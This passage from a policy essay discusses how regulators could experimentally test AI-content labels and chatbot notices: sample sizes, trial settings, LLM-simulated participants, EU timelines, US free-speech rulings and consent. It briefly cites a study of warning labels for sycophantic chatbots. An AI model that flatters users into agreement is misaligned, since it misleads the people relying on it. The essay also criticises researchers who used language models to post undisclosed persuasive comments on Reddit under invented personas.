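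| All fake videos, if a third carry it | −1.3 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| All fake videos, if 90% carry it | −5.3 | −8.8 | −12.0 |

An experiment that labelled every fake would favour the strongest wording, but that wording does worst if platforms label only a third of fakes, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on sensitive topics. The last row assumes that labelling more fakes does not increase the effect on unlabelled videos, so the experiment should also vary the share of fakes that are labelled.

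### The right people, for long enough

Participants should resemble the people who watch videos on social media, but volunteers from online panels often do not. The average age in the German sample was 31, and only four of the 877 participants were 65 or older.

When a sample doesn't match the real audience, researchers can partly correct for the difference by weighting. They estimate the effect in each group of people and average the estimates using each group's share of the audience. Suppose a label lowers belief by 10 points among people under 50 and by 4 points among older people. The average effect would be 9.4 points in a sample where 90% are under 50, but 7 points in an audience split evenly between the two groups. If the sample includes only four people over 65, that is too few to estimate the effect for everyone that age, so the regulator would have to recruit more older viewers.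 Weighting also corrects only for traits that researchers have measured. People who join survey panels may read more carefully than others of the same age, and weighting by age won't correct for that difference.

The trial should run for weeks, since people may stop noticing a label or start to rely on it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longest independent trials on social media, which lasted six months around the 2024 American election. Participants installed a browser extension that changed which posts they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a change on a platform. A regulator with less time could compare the effect in the first and sixth weeks to see whether it is fading.

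People drop out of long trials. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, and 9,386 of them kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. The first survey drew 16,823 responses and the last drew 3,739. Researchers have to check whether one label drove away more people than another, because that would distort the comparison. Stray and colleagues found no such difference between their groups.

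### A decision rule written in advance

The regulator should publish how the results will determine its decision before the first participant joins. For example, it could commit to adopting the label that most reduces average belief in fake videos, labeled and unlabeled together, when the share labeled matches what platforms now achieve. The reduction would have to be at least 1.5 points, and belief in real videos labeled by mistake could fall by no more than 10 points. If no label met both conditions, the regulator would adopt none.

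With the invented results, this rule selects "AI-generated". The strongest wording would fail even at 90% coverage because it does too much damage to real footage. Someone who cared less about mistakes would set a different limit, and an experiment can't determine which limit is right. Setting the limit early stops the regulator from choosing one that favors the label it already prefers.

Publishing an experiment's plan lets readers see any later changes to it. Pawelczyk and colleagues had planned another group with a combined label, much like the strongest wording here. They dropped it because their budget would have left too few people in each group, and they reported the change.

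The regulator should then test the winning label again on new people, because the best performer in any comparison has probably had some luck.

### How many people each group needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. For two groups of equal size, each group then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

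people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 2 from the fact that luck affects the averages of both groups. The researchers behind *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* wanted to be able to detect an effect of 0.15. They recruited 700 people per group, and the formula gives 698.

| Comparison | d | People per group |
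|---|---|---|
| A label against no label, in a survey | 0.3 | 175 |
| Two labels whose effects are 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| The first comparison in the field, if the effect is 17 times smaller | 0.018 | 50,400 |

The number of people a trial needs grows with the square of how much the effect shrinks, so an effect 17 times smaller, as with the French food labels, needs 289 times as many people. With four groups, that is more than 200,000 people. No standard factor exists for scaling down a survey's effect, so the regulator should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would justify the rule. A trial designed around the survey's effect would probably miss a smaller one that still mattered.

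Choosing between two labels that both work takes about nine times as many people as showing that one of them works (second row).

Surveying the same people before and after the trial reduces the number of people needed. If the two sets of answers have correlation r, researchers need about 1 − r² times as many people. At r = 0.8, that cuts 50,400 to about 18,100. Stray and colleagues detected a fall of 0.027 standard deviations in their index of political hostility, for which the basic formula would require about 21,500 people per group. They detected it with 9,386 people in total, partly because they compared people with their own earlier answers.

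Assigning whole regions instead of individuals requires a larger sample, because people in the same region resemble each other. With m people in each region and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large. If m is 1,000 and ρ is only 0.01, the sample has to be about 11 times as large.

### Where to run the experiment

*Open Platform Field Experiments* compares the main settings for social media research and concludes that no established setting combines high realism with all the other properties researchers want. The table adds a staged rollout, in which the rule starts on different dates in different places, in an order the regulator chooses by lot.

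| Setting | Control over what people see | Realism | Main cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | High | Low | Paying participants | Almost anyone |
| Simulated feed | High | Low to medium | Building the feed | A team with programmers |
| Browser extension | Medium | Medium to high | Software, and people willing to install it | A team with programmers |
| Open platform, such as Bluesky | Medium to high | High, for that platform's users | Software, and recruiting users | A team with programmers |
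| Trial run by the platform | High | High | Little, since the platform has the tools and users | The platform, or researchers it accepts |
| Staged rollout | Low | Highest, since it tests the rule itself | Delay in the places that start late | A government |

Surveys are cheap. Pawelczyk and colleagues spent £2,132 on recruitment, about £2.40 per person.

Some newer tools fall between a simulated feed and a real one. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built software that inserts researchers' posts into the older version of Reddit's website in a participant's browser and stops votes and comments from reaching Reddit. They asked 219 people how the posts came across and found no significant differences between the types of post. But their test could rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, so participants may still have found some posts less convincing.

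A browser extension can change people's own feeds, but Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw in mobile apps. That is a serious gap when testing a rule on video, because many people watch videos on their phones. An open platform such as Bluesky lets outsiders change feeds, apps and moderation without the company's permission, though its users may differ from those of Instagram or TikTok.

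Experiments can also reach ordinary users through advertisements. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used Meta's own testing tool to vary the comments beneath its Facebook advertisements, and reached about a million users in under three weeks. A regulator could show three versions of a labelled video in the same way. It would learn who clicked or commented but not what they believed, and would have to use harmless fakes because it would be spreading them itself.

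The settings work best in sequence. A survey of a few thousand people can rule out wordings that confuse people or have no effect. A simulated feed or a browser extension can then show what happens to unlabelled videos over several weeks. Only a platform-run trial or a staged rollout is likely to have enough people to measure a small effect on ordinary behaviour, so the regulator should save those for the last one or two candidates.

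### Asking experts to guess

A regulator can collect expert forecasts cheaply and within a week. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied all 100 projects posted on a public forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts, and had results for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

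Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but experts in the relevant field were not. More confident forecasters were less accurate. The regulator should therefore average many forecasts and trust the most confident adviser no more than the others. In a revised version of the paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink the forecasts to correct for overestimation and give more weight to forecasters with a good record.

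Expert forecasts are a better guide to how large the trial should be than to which label to adopt. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that experts as a group were better than non-experts at predicting results, but not at ranking treatments from best to worst.

### Participants simulated by language models

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate the participants. They describe a person to the model, such as a 52-year-old nurse from Leipzig, show it the label and the video, and ask what that person would believe. They repeat this for thousands of invented people, with and without the label, and use the difference in answers as the forecast.

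*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour. GPT-4 simulated 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants in total. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, and the correlation was lower for a second set of 15 very large studies.

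Simulations are worse at identifying a label that has no effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A regulator who relied on such a simulation would probably conclude that all three labels worked.

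Realistic simulated answers do not guarantee a correct forecast, just as realistic answers did not in the British credit card survey. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models to simulate an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted people's answers about as accurately as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Beliefs and actions were also much more closely linked in the simulated answers than they are in people, and the models' errors were largest for actions.

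Behaviour in the field is even harder to predict. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, compared simulations with two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample set aside for checking. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After further training on a small pilot from the same trial, the models mostly repeated the pilot's results, including its errors. Their forecasts were no better than assuming that the payment and the other treatments had no effect.

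GPT-4o did estimate 4.2 points for the payment without any such training. That was also the published result, which the model may have seen.

These studies mostly used older or smaller models, and newer ones forecast better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to predict results directly from researchers' published plans, without simulating participants. On 862 results that first appeared in May 2026 or later, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

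Forecasts with an error of 0.053 are accurate enough to warn a regulator that a label will have a small effect, but not to measure that effect, because the error is about three times the field effect of 0.018 in the sample size table. A forecast also predicts the result of the planned study, so a model that predicted the British credit card survey perfectly would have been just as wrong about real bills as the survey was.

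Combining simulated answers with a real sample is safer, because the real answers can correct the model's errors, but the gains are modest. In the Swedish trial, adding simulated answers was worth up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people, and a simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did almost as well. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) concludes that polling many models cannot substitute for real people, and that simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey.

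Simulated participants may be most useful for finding bad questions. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, read the reasoning that models produced before answering a draft survey. One question asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past 30 days. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, so the question mixed exposure with skill at detection. This method can help even if the models' answers are inaccurate, because a researcher can see that the question allows both readings. In a test with 12 researchers, critiques produced this way often matched problems that the researchers found only in later pilots with people.

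### When the AI changes before the results arrive

A trial of a chatbot notice can be out of date by the time it is published. The sycophancy experiment, which came out in June 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Four of the six models that Vivalt compared in November 2026 had training data up to December 2025 or later, so they were at most about a year old. Raising funds, recruiting people, running the trial for several weeks and analysing the results can easily take longer than a year.

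A new model can change a notice's effect by making fewer mistakes, persuading people better or generating more convincing videos. The regulator should therefore test each notice with several models and randomise which one each participant gets. Tests of the video labels should use clips from several generators, including the most realistic.

The number of models then limits what the trial can show. Suppose an error warning raises the share of wrong answers people catch by an average of 5 points, and the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points. With four models, the average is uncertain by about 2 / √4 = 1 point, however many people take part. The effect on a model that the trial did not include would typically differ from the average by

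2 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 2.2 points.

Doubling the number of participants would not reduce either figure, but adding models would reduce the uncertainty about the average.

Researchers should also report the date, the exact version of each model, and the conditions that are likely to change. For a notice that a chatbot is a machine, the most important condition is u, the share of people who would take the chatbot for a human without the notice. The predicted effect is u × e, where e is people's reaction to finding out. If u was 40% in the trial and a quick survey two years later puts it at 10%, the formula predicts about a quarter of the original effect, provided e has not changed. For an error warning, the equivalent condition is how often the chatbot is wrong.

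Small repeat tests can check whether that assumption still holds. When a widely used model changes, the regulator could rerun the survey stage with a few hundred people and compare the result with the original. A large difference would be a reason to repeat the field trial.

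## When can a regulator run such an experiment, and what weight does it carry in law?

The European Commission opened its consultation on the labelling code on 4 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). It published the final text nine months later, on 10 June 2026, and the duties began 53 days after that. A six-month trial, like Stray and colleagues' social media trial, would have taken up most of the drafting period.

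### Nine months to write a code

In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, asked for studies of how well people recognise AI content with and without labels, including experiments and eye-tracking. They also asked for research on similar labels, such as those on advertisements. Participants had until 23 January 2026 to reply, so the request could mostly bring in existing research. The drafters admitted they had "insufficient time" to make detailed proposals on every issue.

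Sample icons first appeared in the second draft on 5 March, and feedback was due by 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The table shows what would have fitted into each stage.

| Period | Length | What researchers could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| First draft to feedback deadline | About 5 weeks | Wordings, in a survey, plus expert forecasts |
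| Sample icons to final code | 14 weeks | Icons in a survey, a repeat on new people, and a simulated feed for a few weeks |
| Final code to start of duties | 7½ weeks | The final icons, too late to change the code before companies had to comply |
| Start of duties to first review | Up to about 22 months | Different labels on real platforms, over several months |

The Commission tested its icons on users, but it had time for much more testing than it has published. The 14 weeks were long enough to survey a few thousand people using true and false posts, some of them unlabelled, though not to run a long trial on real feeds.

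The Commission could also have begun comparing wordings 13 months before it opened the consultation, because the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and already contained the labelling duty. France took 21 months to get from its health law to its official food label, which gave it time for both a laboratory experiment and a supermarket trial.

Good test results do not necessarily determine a label's wording. The EU icons did best with an added word, but the code makes the word optional. PPC Land reports a possible reason from the law firm Bird & Bird, which is that calling a work "generated" may suggest it has no human author and could weaken its copyright protection.

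The European Commission reviews the code at least every two years, which leaves room for more testing. Where the law requires labels, a trial can no longer include a group without them, but researchers can still compare designs that comply, such as the plain icon and the icon with a word. That would show which label is better, but not how much either helps compared with no label.

### Permission to ask questions

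American federal agencies face a further delay because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more members of the public, even if answering is voluntary. An agency must invite public comment for 60 days and then for another 30, and the whole process often takes six to nine months. An agency on the EU's timetable might not get approval for its survey until its rule was due to be published.

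In 2010, Cass Sunstein, who then ran the part of the budget office that grants these approvals, issued guidance asking agencies to test short disclosures in advance where feasible and to monitor their effects afterwards. Agencies can speed this up by getting one general approval that covers many small tests of wording. The Act does not bind state governments, which wrote the American chatbot laws, so California and New York could have tested their three-hour reminders without federal approval.

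### Getting a company to take part

A ministerial decree authorised the French health ministry's supermarket trial, and the ministry published the protocol in April 2016, five months before the first stickers went on. Joining was voluntary, but Dubois and colleagues report that 29 manufacturers and all three retailers agreed. The companies had a reason to cooperate, since the government was about to choose one of four labels and some companies had a favourite.

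British credit card lenders had no such reason. According to Guttman-Kenney, the Financial Conduct Authority spent about two years looking for one to hide the minimum payment from its customers, and found none "willing and/or able". When an American lender ran a similar test in 2025, it stayed anonymous and kept the right to check the paper for confidential information. It had also assigned 2,337 customers to the wrong groups in December 2024 and had to leave them out. Even a willing company can make mistakes that an outsider would have trouble spotting.

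An AI regulator that wants a platform to test labels needs either a similar incentive or a power to compel. The EU's Digital Services Act provides part of such a power. Its rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU list marking deepfakes among the ways to reduce risks to society. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for these platforms' internal data through the national regulator where the platform is based. The detailed rules mention the results of A/B tests, the randomised comparisons that companies run on their own users. If a platform has already compared two AI labels, researchers can therefore ask for the results.

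But researchers can use the Act only to obtain data, not to order a new experiment. If the platform never varied its labels at random, its records can show who saw a label and what they did next, but those people may differ in other ways from the people who saw no label. Regulators can ask a platform to explain how it tests its algorithms, and could try to obtain a trial as part of a settlement. A clearer route would be a law requiring each very large platform to run one label comparison a year, chosen by the regulator, and to hand over the data whatever the result. That would also prevent platforms from reporting only the trials that suited them.

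### Why American courts ask for evidence

The US Constitution's free speech clause protects the right of people and companies to stay silent as well as to speak. A company that has to print a notice can therefore challenge the rule in court. How much evidence the government needs depends on the kind of speech, and judges apply roughly three levels of review.

| Review | Typical case | What the government must show | What an experiment could add |
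|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product | A legitimate aim, and no undue burden | Whether people understand the notice, and whether a smaller one works as well |
| Intermediate | Other rules on advertising and sales | That the rule directly and materially advances a substantial aim without going further than needed | The size of the effect on that aim |
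| Strict | Rules on political or creative speech that depend on its content | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to reach it | Whether gentler measures fail |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned how much the level matters when it tried to put pictures on cigarette packs. It had tested its designs on 18,000 people online, showing some the new text in the old format on the side of the pack and others the new text with a picture. The survey asked about their intentions, knowledge of the risks and emotions, such as whether they felt afraid or discouraged. The FDA conceded that a single exposure could not support firm conclusions about long-term effects, and that the study measured which warnings worked better, not how well warnings worked overall.

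The FDA's evidence was enough to choose between graphic cigarette warnings but not to defend the rule requiring them. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied intermediate scrutiny and struck the warnings down by two votes to one. The FDA had said the warnings were meant to reduce smoking, but the majority found not "a shred of evidence" that they would. It said the agency was only speculating that people who thought more about quitting would quit. It also pointed to the FDA's own estimate that the smoking rate would fall by about 0.4%, or 0.088 percentage points, which the agency could not distinguish from zero.

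The judges were right to be wary of stated intentions, as the British credit card survey later showed. Their reasoning from national statistics was weaker. They thought the lack of data showing lower smoking rates abroad "strongly implies" that the warnings do little, but the Canadian surveys were too small to detect the half-point fall that the later trial by Brewer and colleagues suggests. Had that trial been available at the time of the ruling, four years earlier, it might have changed the argument, although the FDA would still have had to estimate the effect on the national smoking rate from a month-long trial.

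The judges disagreed about which outcome counted. Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, argued that the FDA also aimed to inform people about the risks of smoking, and that its evidence on this was much better. The majority replied that "effective" communication meant nothing without a measure of what it was supposed to achieve.

When the FDA issued new cigarette warnings in 2020, it changed its stated aim to greater public understanding and chose pictures that a medical illustrator had drawn to match the text. By then the Washington court had overruled the part of its decision that reserved lenient review for rules against deception. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the Fifth Circuit found the warnings factual and uncontroversial, applied lenient review and upheld them. A lower court had faulted the FDA for never testing smaller or differently placed warnings,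 but under lenient review that omission did not invalidate the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' challenge in November 2024, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*.

The companies still had other arguments. Congress had written nine warnings, but the FDA reworded most of them and issued eleven. In January 2025 the lower court put the rule on hold again because it thought the agency had probably exceeded its powers. A regulator can therefore waste a good experiment by testing wordings that its statute does not let it adopt. A legislature that wants tested notices should state their purpose and let the regulator choose the wording.

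These cases give American regulators an awkward incentive to promise less. An agency that claims only that its rule will improve people's understanding can defend the rule with a survey, while one that claims its rule will change behaviour may need a field trial. The first rule is safer in court, but nobody will have tested whether it helps.

### Labels on political jokes

A notice that a customer-service chatbot is a machine states a plain fact about a company's own product, so courts would probably be lenient in reviewing a rule that requires it. Rules requiring labels on political deepfakes are harder to defend. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-made election content and allowed satire only if it was labeled as manipulated. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued along with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

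In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state. He accepted, partly on expert evidence, that political deepfakes can influence voters and that the state had a compelling interest in dealing with them. But California had not shown that milder measures would fail. Its expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to fact-checking tools already in use, such as the Community Notes that X users attach to misleading posts. Neither expert offered a test of a label against a fact-check, which an experiment could have provided.

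The size of the label also mattered. The required text would often have filled the whole screen, and the judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He cited an earlier case in which an appeals court rejected San Francisco's health warning on sugary drink advertisements because it took up 20% of the space, when evidence showed that a warning half the size would work. A regulator can therefore protect a rule by testing a smaller label first and adopting the result. Otherwise, opponents could run the same experiment and use it to get the rule struck down.

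Evidence on size alone would not have saved AB 2839. The judge found that the law would single out satire even without the size requirement, and he objected to other parts, including its vague test of harm to a candidate's prospects. His order protects only the people who sued. In the same month he struck down a related law on large platforms, AB 2655, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for most of what users post, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). He did not decide the free speech question in that case, Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* reports.

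A label's wording could matter as much as its size. An American court would be more likely to treat "may be misleading" as an opinion that the state is forcing people to express, because it is a judgement that a speaker can dispute, whereas "AI-generated" is a factual claim that can be checked. Experiments suggest that harm labels such as "may be misleading" do more to discourage sharing, so a regulator could find that the most effective wording is the one it is least able to require.

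### Consent and deception

The most realistic way to learn what a disclosure rule changes is to watch people who do not know that AI is involved. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did roughly this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with millions of members where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing it. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the age, ethnicity and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts.

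The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment and that the subject was important enough to justify not asking. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

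The Reddit researchers were right that consent affects the result. People who sign a form saying they may be talking to an AI will seldom mistake a chatbot for a human, so an experiment on them would understate the effect of a notice. But that does not make secrecy acceptable, because the regulator would be deceiving the public to test a rule against deception. The Reddit users had not agreed to take part in anything, and a machine sent them invented personal stories about rape.

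Researchers can reduce the conflict in several ways. They can invite people to a study of online discussion without mentioning AI, avoid sensitive subjects, and explain everything at the end, when participants can withdraw their data. They can also ask a separate sample of ordinary users what those users think they are talking to, and use the answers to correct the result. In Europe, a control group that isn't told about the AI may now be illegal. Luo and colleagues' loan calls, in which some customers were never told that the caller was a chatbot, would break Article 50 unless that was obvious to the customers.

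Individual consent is not always necessary. In the French supermarket trial, leaflets named the purpose and sponsors, but shoppers did not sign consent forms. That seems reasonable when the treatment is accurate information about a product and the control group gets what it would have had anyway. The American credit card test needed more care because it withheld a useful number from some customers. A university ethics board approved it, and the app still showed the minimum payment to anyone who tried to pay less than that.

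### Drawing lots for a rule

The remaining option is a staged rollout in random order. In *Randomizing Law* (2011), the legal scholars Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argued that governments should randomly assign people or firms to different legal rules, much as medical researchers assign patients to drugs.

A law could require each companion chatbot operator to turn on a New York-style reminder in January for a random half of its accounts and in July for the rest. An operator with a million users would have 500,000 in each group, far more than the 78,000 needed to detect a 50% rise in suicidal crises. The law would bind every operator, so no company could withdraw because it disliked the early figures, as the second British lender did. The comparison would end in July, so effects that take years to appear would remain unknown.

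A lottery treats people more equally than most phased rules, which often start with large companies or particular regions, and in this example the difference in treatment lasts six months. The objection that the law should treat everyone alike is strongest when officials already have good evidence that the rule works, because they would then be withholding a known benefit. They don't have such evidence for reminders, and some researchers fear reminders could cause harm. France's constitution expressly allows laws and regulations to include experimental provisions if their purpose and duration are limited.

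American agencies need clear authority from Congress to run such experiments. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, for every third stock on a ranked list of about 3,000. Two years later it dropped the restriction for all of them. In 2018 it approved another experiment, which would have limited the fees that stock exchanges charge for some shares and not others. The exchanges sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not impose such costs merely to collect data on whether there was a problem to regulate. A legislature could avoid that dispute by writing the staggered start into the statute, along with the outcome to measure and what happens to the rule if the trial shows harm.
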